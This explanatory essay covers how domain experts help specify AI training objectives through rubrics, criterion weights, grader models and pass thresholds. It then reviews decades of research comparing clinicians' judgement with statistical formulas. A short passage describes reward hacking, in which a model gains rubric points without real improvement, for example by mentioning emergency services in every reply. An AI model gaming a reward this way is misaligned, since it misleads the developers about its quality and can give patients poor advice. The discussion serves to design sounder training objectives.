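# Where domain expertise adds value in specifying and fitting AI training objectives

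## The points at which an expert can contribute to training

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well by some standard. An algorithm sets the parameters, which number in the billions in a large language model, but people choose the standard. Choosing it well often requires knowledge of a subject other than machine learning, such as medicine for a model that answers patients, law for one that drafts contracts, or plant pathology for one that diagnoses soybean diseases. A domain expert is a person trained in such a subject. Domain experts can help at several points in a model's development, and their help may be more valuable at some points than at others.

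### Specification and fitting

Nearly all training follows one pattern:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S\big(x_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are examples, such as n questions from patients. The model with parameters θ is f_θ, so f_θ(xᵢ) is its answer to question i. S is a scoring rule that assigns a number to each question and answer. The objective is to find the parameters that give the highest average score over the examples.

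Fitting is the search for those parameters. Someone has to choose everything else in the formula, including which questions go in, how many there are, what earns a high score, and what kind of model f is. Machine-learning engineers usually choose the kind of model. The other choices, together with the choice of a final test, make up the specification. Even the plain average is a choice, since it gives a question about a heart attack the same influence as a question about a sprained ankle.

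Better fitting can't repair a bad specification. If S happens to favour long answers, a stronger algorithm will produce longer answers.

### One patient, four stages

Suppose a company wants a model that answers patients' questions. A 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since the morning and his left arm aches, and he asks whether it can wait until tomorrow.

Specification starts with problem framing, which means choosing the outcome the model should bring about. The company might aim for a patient who is satisfied with the reply, a reply that physicians approve of, or a patient who is alive and well six weeks later. These aims easily conflict. A soothing reply might please this man but lead to his death, while a model that sent everyone to hospital would keep him safe but inconvenience thousands of others. The most important outcome, the patient's health, is also the slowest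 to observe, so builders often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as physicians' approval.

Experts can next help choose what to look at. For a system that predicts something, this means choosing measures, the inputs to the prediction. Hospital doctors who assess chest pain can use the HEART score, which has five: the patient's history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A chat model has no electrocardiogram or blood sample, and judging how much the remaining three can support takes some medical knowledge. For a system that writes, experts can instead choose a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases for which physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. The number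 came from a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Shorter lists missed the core of a case, and longer ones spread the marks over trivial details.

Labels are human judgments of individual examples. For example, a physician might read a model's reply to a man with a tight chest and tick the criteria it meets, or say which of two replies is better. Physicians may also write a reference answer, which is an example of a good reply that guides graders.

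The last stage of specification is evaluation: which cases to hold back for the test, and what score counts as good. A result of 12 criteria out of 30 sounds dismal, but compared with what? Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark those answers. The physicians' answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average, so the researchers put the threshold at 10, below which an answer earns no credit on their main measure. A pass mark chosen from an armchair would probably have been a good deal higher. (Residents made up 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote and marked these answers, and a panel of senior specialists might have put the threshold elsewhere.)

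Besides these four stages, an expert can take part in fitting, for instance by deciding how much weight an aching arm should get relative to age. Whether this helps is one of the oldest questions in the field.

### Two ways of fitting

In supervised learning, each training example includes the right output, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's output resembles it. The score S measures how closely the model's output agrees with what the human supplied. If physicians write replies to thousands of patients, a model can learn to write similar ones. Experts can also supply just a yes or no. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on 52,209 such verdicts from physicians to predict whether a physician would say a given answer meets a given criterion.

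In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying ones it is given. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests. No such check exists for a reply about chest pain, so developers use a grader model, a second language model that scores the answer.

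*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop, run on medical questions. The model in training writes 16 answers to a question, and a grader model scores each one using a rubric for that question. The algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The slightly changed model then answers the next questions.

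No physician takes part in that loop, so whatever physicians know about chest pain has to be in the rubric or the grader model before it starts. Any mistakes are also there from the start, and training amplifies them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from Surge AI, a company that produces training data. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader model marked a poem down for the words "his heart". The fix was to specify that the criterion meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Surge's rubric writers look for such faults by marking a sample answer by hand and checking that the grader gives the same verdict. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the grader's verdict flips too.

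Uncorrected faults of this kind can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores higher on the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if one criterion for the chest-pain question is that the reply mentions emergency services, a model can earn the points by mentioning them in every reply, even replies about sprained ankles.

### From criteria to a number

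Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, and a rubric yields a column of ticks. The usual way to get from one to the other, and the one that Gunjal and colleagues set out, is to divide the weights of the satisfied criteria by the sum of all the weights:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

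The man with the tight chest could receive either of two replies. Reply A tells him in two short sentences to call an ambulance and not to drive. Reply B explains clearly that the cause could be a strained muscle or a heart attack, lists symptoms that would be more alarming, and suggests seeing a doctor this week.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call emergency services now | 5 | yes | no |
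| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 2 | no | yes |
| Lists symptoms that would be more alarming | 2 | no | yes |
| Uses words a lay reader understands | 1 | yes | yes |

The weights add up to 10, so reply A scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6 and reply B scores (2 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.5. With equal weights, A would score 0.5 for meeting two of the four criteria and B would score 0.75 for meeting three, so training would push the model towards the reply that leaves a possible heart attack until later in the week. Even with the unequal weights, A leads by only 0.1, and a physician who saw the weighted scores would probably want to raise the 5. Raising it to 10 would change the scores to 0.73 and 0.33. Zheng and colleagues gave all 30 of their criteria equal weight, and concede that this does not capture how much more dangerous some errors are than others.

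A common variant adds penalties. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, a criterion can carry anything from −10 to +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the total is divided by the sum of the positive points only, and that a negative result becomes zero. If the table had a fifth line, worth −8, for advising the patient to sleep it off, a version of reply B that included this advice would score (5 − 8)/10, which becomes zero.

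### Who should set the weights

The weights in a training objective can be either specified or fitted. If someone measures the outcome, an algorithm can fit the weights to it like any other parameter. Otherwise, a person or a model has to choose them.

Software is a good example of the first situation, because tests show whether a program works. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to predict, from the early part of an AI agent's work on a programming task, whether the finished program would pass its tests. A strong language model wrote the criteria and gave each a weight. The researchers then took pairs of attempts at the same task, one that passed and one that failed, and counted how often the rubric scored the passing attempt higher. With the language model's weights, it did so in 66.41% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept the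 criteria but used an algorithm to search for better weights, the figure rose to 72.88% on 3,410 pairs that the search had not used. They report that the criteria were usually sensible, but that the original weights gave too much importance to secondary behaviour and too little to the main way in which a task went wrong. They did not try weights from experienced programmers, which might have been a better starting point.

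There is nothing comparable to fit to for the chest-pain reply, because the man gets only one reply and nobody learns what would have happened after the other. People therefore set the values by judgement. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, instructs rubric designers to award up to 10 points per item according to its clinical and informational importance, and to deduct up to 10 for misleading content. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents summarise clinical evidence, one fabricated citation loses 6 points, while getting both the direction and the size of an effect right earns 5. That ratio reflects a judgement about how bad an invented source is, and it is provisional because physicians are still reviewing the rubrics.

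A language model might set the weights on the criteria instead of an expert. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six sets of paired answers, varying only the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and measured how often the better answer in each pair scored higher. When a language model named the weights outright, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either direction compared with equal weights. When the model judged which of two criteria mattered more, pair by pair, and the weights were computed from those judgments, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points. These gains are small and may reflect a little overfitting, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each set. They also warn that the model may not know enough to rank the criteria in fields such as healthcare.

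People sometimes choose weights by judgment even when outcome data are available to fit them. The designers of the HEART score assigned 0, 1 or 2 points to each of its five measures based on clinical experience and earlier literature, and only afterwards compared the totals with patient outcomes. *The Fast and the Furious* reports the first such comparison, on 122 patients. Within six weeks, one of the 39 patients with a low total had died, had a heart attack or needed a coronary artery procedure, compared with 16 of the 22 with a high total. The study was small and retrospective, but a larger study across several hospitals also found such events in only 0.99% of patients with low totals.

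Most of the older scores were instead built from factors that statistics had tied to death or heart attack. PURSUIT, for example, gives 8 points at age 50 and 12 at age 80, but only 2 for signs of heart failure. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* acknowledges that these scores have a firm statistical basis but still prefers HEART in the emergency department. The older scores identified the highest-risk patients among those already in coronary care, whereas an emergency doctor has to deal with everyone who arrives with chest pain. The usefulness of fitted weights therefore depends on how someone chose to frame the problem.

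### The market for expert work

AI companies now pay large numbers of physicians, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to write tasks and criteria and to grade answers. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits these experts for AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that its contractors grade AI-written work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. At Surge AI, Mehta and colleagues report, one expert drafts a task and a reference answer, the rubric is based on that answer, a second expert reviews all three, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, published in November 2026 by Mercor's chief executive, Foody, says the company's network has more than five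 million experts and announces $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion. Because Foody sells expert work, his claim that AI "is only as useful as the human expertise behind it" is weak evidence of its value, but the amount AI developers spend on this work does show that they expect some benefit from it.

A company that hires a cardiologist to frame the task, write the criteria, label the answers and design the test may well end up with a better model without knowing which of the four improved it, and so which is worth paying for. To find out, someone has to replace the expert at one stage with a formula, an algorithm or another model, keep the other stages the same, and measure how much worse the result gets. Psychologists compared clinicians with simple formulas in this way long before language models existed, and researchers have since compared rubrics written by physicians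 with rubrics written by machines.

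## Clinicians against formulas: admissions, biopsies and psychiatric profiles

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing the accuracy of two ways to predict something about a person from a file of test scores, grades and perhaps interview notes. The prediction might be whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, or whether shock treatment will relieve a patient's depression. In holistic judgement, an expert reads the file and reaches a single overall verdict without following a fixed rule. In mechanical combination, a clerk puts the same facts through a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time.

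### Meehl's conditions

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the kind of problem Meehl had in mind as one with only a few possible answers and data in a form that a rule can process. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives two conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the rule must work from the same data, and researchers must guard against overfitting, usually by testing the rule on people whose data they did not use to fit it. Otherwise, the rule may match the accidents of one sample and look better than it is. Researchers also need to know what eventually happened to each person so they can check the predictions.

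These conditions allow almost any kind of data. A clinician's impression of a patient's face counts, provided the clinician records it as a number or a category. An expert may therefore have supplied every input to the rule. Meehl asked only about the last step, turning the inputs into a prediction.

The earliest comparison he found came from Illinois. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners that experts thought relevant to success on parole, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each as 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, and of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Recht compares these forecasts with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for Burgess's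 count. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the count. The psychiatrists also marked some men as uncertain, while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

Formulas can also work with much more subjective inputs. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and included whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale's designer set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Across five grades of outcome and 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. Psychiatric staff also judged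 the outcomes, which if anything should have favoured their colleagues' forecasts.

### Counting the studies

In 1954, Meehl had about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas. Grove and colleagues later searched for every such study in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behaviour. They found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons, and published the full analysis in 2000. The experts included psychiatrists, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees, and the formulas ranged from a cut-off on a single test to early pattern-recognition programs.

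To compare such different studies, the researchers converted every result to a common scale and treated differences of less than 0.1 as ties. Grove and Meehl explain that 0.1 corresponds to the difference between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time. By this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the formulas' average advantage as 0.12 and call it small but consistent. Recht cites similar results from a later analysis of 48 predictions in mental health, in which 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinicians and the rest were close.

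Grove and Meehl had hoped to find an area where clinicians did better, but the 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they fared against a formula. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. This makes the formulas' 64 wins more impressive, and some of the ties might have gone to the formula if both sides had used the same data. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the formula anyway because it costs less, but a hospital that already employs the clinician may not save much.

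### Choosing, coding and combining

These totals show that expert prediction often falls short, but not at which step. An expert who predicts from a file has to decide which facts matter, read a value for each, and combine the values into a prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, separates these steps and concludes that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

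One of Dawes's examples is his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 its faculty rated 111 graduate students, admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes then asked how well anyone could have predicted these ratings at admission. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula combined the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard entrance test, with undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the selectivity of the student's college. Its correlation was .38 when the weights were fitted on half the students and tested on the others, and .48 when the three measures were put on a common scale and added with equal weights.

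The committee's figure is imprecise because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, as the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. The 95% confidence interval around .19 runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes both of the formula's figures. All 111 students had also been admitted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so a committee that was excellent at spotting hopeless cases would get no credit for it here. The faculty ratings are also a proxy for being a good psychologist, though a committee drawn from the same faculty should have been well placed to predict them.

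Dawes and colleagues describe a follow-up that avoids the small sample. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee considered and later rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The department adopted the cut-off, and Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above it. He then secretly passed them some applicants from below it who had a particular strength that their grades and test scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. This shows that a simple rule can reproduce a committee's rejections, but not that those rejections were right. It does suggest that much of the time spent reading those files was wasted.

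Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, separates coding from combining more cleanly, because the same doctors did both. All 193 patients had died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. Three pathologists examined the patients' biopsy slides, rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A regression on the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly but reliably when tested on new cases. So the pathologists had recorded useful information in their feature ratings but failed to carry it into their overall ratings.

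One objection to this reading is that the pathologists were rating the severity of the disease, while the regression was fitted to months of survival, which is what Einhorn scored. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compared the pathologists with formulas that copied their own way of weighting the nine features, and the formulas did no better (the difference in correlation was −.01). The pathologists therefore seem to have had the wrong idea of how the features related to survival, which they may never have had the chance to learn, and carelessness or inconsistency was probably not the problem.

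### Replacing experts with models of themselves

A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnoses were known. Each psychologist judged whether patients were neurotic or psychotic from their 11 scores on a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. For each psychologist, Goldberg used regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgements, without using the diagnoses. He then checked the psychologists and the formulas against the diagnoses, and 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

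A formula fitted to a psychologist's judgements can predict outcomes more accurately than the psychologist. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the only plausible explanation is that human judgement is noisy. A psychologist who sees the same profile twice will often give different answers, depending on mood, fatigue or the previous case. The formula applies the psychologist's general policy the same way every time.

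Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether the policy is the valuable part of the expert by giving the measures random weights. They fixed only the direction of each measure, so that a higher value always predicted a higher outcome, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of five data sets. The table shows the correlation of each kind of prediction with the true outcome. The fitted weights are tested on cases not used to fit them.

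| Prediction | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon, by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
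| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The copies always did better than the judges, but on the whole random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than both in every row. Once someone had fixed the direction of each measure, whatever these judges knew about the measures' relative importance added little.

Two rows need some caution, because the judges who predicted the Illinois grades were graduate students with no special experience of the task. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 of 52 prediction tasks from 35 studies. The average gain in correlation was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts includes zero. When they corrected for measurement error in a subset of the studies, the gains were larger and the difference between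 experts and novices was less clear. Removing an expert's inconsistency probably helps a little, but the most striking figures come from non-experts.

Bank lending supplied the one published exception that Dawes knew of. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms, from a list of 60, that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers used five financial ratios that they had requested. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while linear copies of their judgments classified 72% correctly, and 77% of the officers did better than their own copy. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were badly skewed, with a few extreme values that could distort a linear formula. When he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the copies, 72% of the copies did better than the officers, so the original result had depended on how the inputs were coded. Most of the accuracy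 came from choosing the right ratio. Dawes noted that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better than that.

### Why equal weights work

On new cases, equal weights can do better than weights fitted by an algorithm, though they can't on the data used for fitting. In the Oregon sample, the weights that best fitted all 111 students had a correlation of .54. But when two measures overlap, as test scores and grades do, a few unusual students can shift much of the weight from one to the other, and the next group's unusual students will differ in other ways. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per measure before they do better than equal weights on new data.

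The table fits this fairly well. The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 measures, or 9 students per measure, and equal weights did slightly better than fitted ones. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights did much better than equal ones, at .46 against .34. With plenty of outcome data, an algorithm can learn something about the weights that neither the clinicians nor a plain sum captured.

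Equal weights also lose less accuracy than one might expect, because different sets of weights give similar results as long as each measure is weighted in the right direction. If X and Y are uncorrelated measures on a common scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80, even though the relative weights they give the two measures differ by a factor of four. If X and Y correlate at .5, as related measures often do, the totals correlate at .93.

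A short formula shows what a plain sum can achieve. Suppose there are m measures on a common scale, measure i has correlation rᵢ with the outcome, and the average correlation among the measures is r̄. Then the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

$$R = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,\bar r}}$$

Three measures that each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with one another give R = 0.9/√4.2, or about .44. Another measure will help if it predicts the outcome about as well as the others and doesn't duplicate them. A much weaker one can lower R. For example, adding a measure that correlates .1 with the outcome to an unrelated one that correlates .5 lowers R from .50 to 0.6/√2, or about .42. A measure with the wrong sign subtracts from the numerator, which is why the direction matters much more than the weight.

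It takes some expertise to know whether a higher value of a measure predicts a higher or lower outcome, and to check that the direction is consistent. Equal weights require what Dawes calls a conditionally monotone relationship, meaning that a higher value of each measure predicts a higher outcome whatever the other measures show. Many raw measurements don't meet this condition. In a patient with an infection, for example, very low and very high body temperatures are both bad signs. A physician who knows this can replace temperature with its distance from normal, which can then be added to the other measures.

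### Two applicants

Dawes asks how to compare an applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants at the time had GRE scores between about 500 and 800 and GPAs between 3.0 and 4.0. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation puts the two measures on a common scale. Dawes doesn't give these values, but averages of 650 for the GRE and 3.5 for the GPA, with standard deviations of 75 and 0.25, would fit his ranges.

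| | GRE | GPA | GRE, standardised | GPA, standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 | 3.3 | +1.33 | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Applicant B | 680 | 3.7 | +0.40 | +0.80 | +1.20 |

Applicant B comes out ahead. Adding the raw numbers would have put A ahead, 753.3 to 683.7, because a difference of 0.4 in grades is tiny compared with 70 points on a test. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than other formulas. An admissions officer who reads the two files without knowing how widely grades and scores vary could easily make a similar mistake.

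The choice of weights can still decide an individual case. If the GRE counted more than about 1.7 times as much as the GPA, A would rank above B. Dawes's claim is about the ranking of the whole applicant pool, which would hardly change.

Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlation was the wrong standard, because some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions are about picking the best few from a pool, which requires only a good ranking. That seems right for graduate admissions but is much less convincing for a patient with chest pain, where missing a heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital and a single finding can outweigh everything else. None of the evidence for equal weights came from tasks in which one measure ought to override the others.

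### Outcomes that nobody can measure

Fitting weights requires data on an outcome, and the outcome people care about is often unavailable. A graduate school, for example, would like to admit students who will have fulfilling careers as psychologists. Dawes calls this "professional self-actualization" and admits that nobody has defined it well. Even with a good definition, the school would have to wait at least 20 years after the students' doctorates to measure it.

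Dawes argues against relying on an expert's overall judgement when nobody can check the result, although most people conclude that such decisions call for it. A school choosing students, for example, believes that intelligence, past accomplishment and an ability to impress colleagues all help, and it has a rough measure of each in test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. To weight these measures equally, the school needs to know only which ones to include and whether a higher value counts for or against an applicant. Experts combine information badly when someone can check them, so there is little reason to think they do it better when nobody can.

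His best example concerns the Denver police, who in 1974 wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. The police said these would stop an attacker more reliably, while opponents said they would cause terrible injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its choice. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do, and got three answers: stop an attacker from shooting back, avoid serious injury, and avoid harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate each available bullet on all three, without asking which one the city should buy. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet with the highest total had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

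The experts' ratings left only eight bullets that no other bullet matched or beat on both stopping power and risk of harm. Dawes points out in a footnote that any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. The choice of measures and the experts' ratings had already eliminated the rest.

Dawes's argument is weak because it extends a finding from cases with a measured outcome to cases without one, where nobody can test it. If the school is wrong about whether a trait helps or hurts, for instance because people who impress their colleagues make worse psychologists, no data will reveal the mistake. Developers who write rubrics for medical answers usually have no measured outcome either, and as the chest-pain replies showed, equal weights can give the more dangerous answer the higher score.

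### Closer results in medicine

Recent evidence from medicine is more favorable to the experts. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviews 41 studies that compared clinicians with models at predicting patient outcomes. Most of the studies measured discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will have the outcome from patients who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

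The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. In 124 direct comparisons, the models did significantly better in 31, the clinicians in 35, and 58 showed no significant difference. This is very different from 64 wins to 8. The evidence is poor, though, since the reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias.

One possible reason for the difference is that clinicians at the bedside have information that the model lacks. Dawes and colleagues noticed this in the few medical studies they knew of in which doctors did better. In one, a critical-care physician predicted outcomes more accurately than APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness, but the physician had also examined the patients and taken their histories. (A later version, APACHE-III, did better than physicians.) But clinicians had extra information in most of Grove's studies too, and they rarely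 did better than the models there. The models may also have been out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades while patients and treatments change, so a hospital may be using weights fitted to a different population.

Four of the studies also compared calibration, and there the models did better. Predictions are well calibrated if they match the observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Calibration doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how patients are ranked, because a clinician who doubled every risk would still rank them in the same order. But it matters a great deal when a hospital sends home patients whose predicted risk is below a certain level. The review therefore undermines the claim that formulas nearly always rank patients better than clinicians do, but it gives no reason to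 prefer clinicians' estimates of the risk itself.

### Judging predictions by their average

Recht accepts Meehl's finding but calls the game rigged, because he thinks the terms of the contest decide the result. Suppose that 100 patients have identical entries in every field that the rule can use, and 30 of them go on to have a heart attack. Nobody can tell these patients apart from those entries alone. Each forecast is penalized by its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none). Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, the lowest possible for any single number. A physician who predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, has an average penalty of 0.25.

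The same reasoning works for any penalty S(p, y), where p is the prediction and y the outcome. If q is the share of patients with data x who have the outcome, the best prediction for all of them is

$$p^{*}(x) = \arg\min_{p}\ \big[\,q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)\,\big]$$

Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation refers to an individual patient. Once people agree on the data, the outcome and the penalty, and judge predictions by their average performance, the best possible predictor is a formula based on past rates. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

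The argument does not fully explain Meehl's evidence. It proves that the best predictor is some formula, but not that the formula a hospital has is closer to the best than its physicians are. Someone has to estimate q from past cases, and the estimate can be poor when there are few of them. Researchers could not have shown by mathematics alone that clinicians predicted less accurately than a tally of 21 parole factors or a sum with equal weights.

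Recht's stronger point concerns what the contest leaves out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's own example. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Any human forecaster would ignore the 90%, but a prediction from a table with no entry for broken legs would still be based on it. Meehl's answer was to count the exceptions too when clinicians claim to have spotted a broken leg, and see how often they are right.

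In the few studies that let experts override a rule, the experts have done badly. Goldberg gave psychologists a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis, which was right about 70% of the time, and let them depart from it. Their judgements were less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a similar study in which people guessed which baseball players had won an award, aided by a rule that was also right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Researchers have also split judgements into a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder that ought to contain any special insight into patterns. Only the weighted-sum part was related to the outcome. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tested experts combined with rules in only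 a few settings, and that clear "broken leg" cases, in which an unusual fact justifies overriding the rule, may have been rare in them.

So Meehl's result survives Recht's criticism as a comparison of clinicians and formulas. But someone has to decide that a case has only two outcomes, that these data fields describe it well enough, and that the average is what counts. Recht points out that the people affected care more about the effect on them than the effect on the average. These are questions of specification, and accurate prediction doesn't settle them, because a formula can accurately predict the wrong outcome.

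### When intuition can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are related to what will happen, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with good feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because baseless intuitions can feel just as certain.

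Fire commanders probably meet both conditions, since buildings usually show signs before they collapse and commanders have seen many fires. Stock pickers fail the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions usually came true.

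These conditions help explain Meehl's results. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters among the occupations in which experts perform well. It lists clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and court judges among those in which experts perform poorly. Meehl and his successors compared nearly the same groups with formulas. Admissions officers see how students turn out only years later, and never see how rejected applicants turn out. Physicians are on both lists, because the same doctor may be skilled at one diagnosis and have had no chance to learn another.

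Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out every day whether they were right. Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study in which two experts and two students predicted temperature and rainfall. Replacing the forecasters with models fitted to their own judgments made no difference to accuracy on any of the four tasks. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if good feedback makes forecasters consistent.

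Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee that an expert will do better than a formula. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by comparing them with their peers, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that a clinician can be better than any novice and still worse than a weighted sum. The conditions are most useful when no formula is available. Mellers and colleagues discuss political forecasting, where analysts predicting how a civil war will spread don't have a large set of comparable past cases. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence agency ran forecasting tournaments on such questions. The winning team, which included some of the paper's authors, collected probabilities from volunteers and combined them with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The inputs to this formula were people's opinions. Training, teamwork and grouping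 the best forecasters improved accuracy, and more than half of the improvement came from reducing noise.

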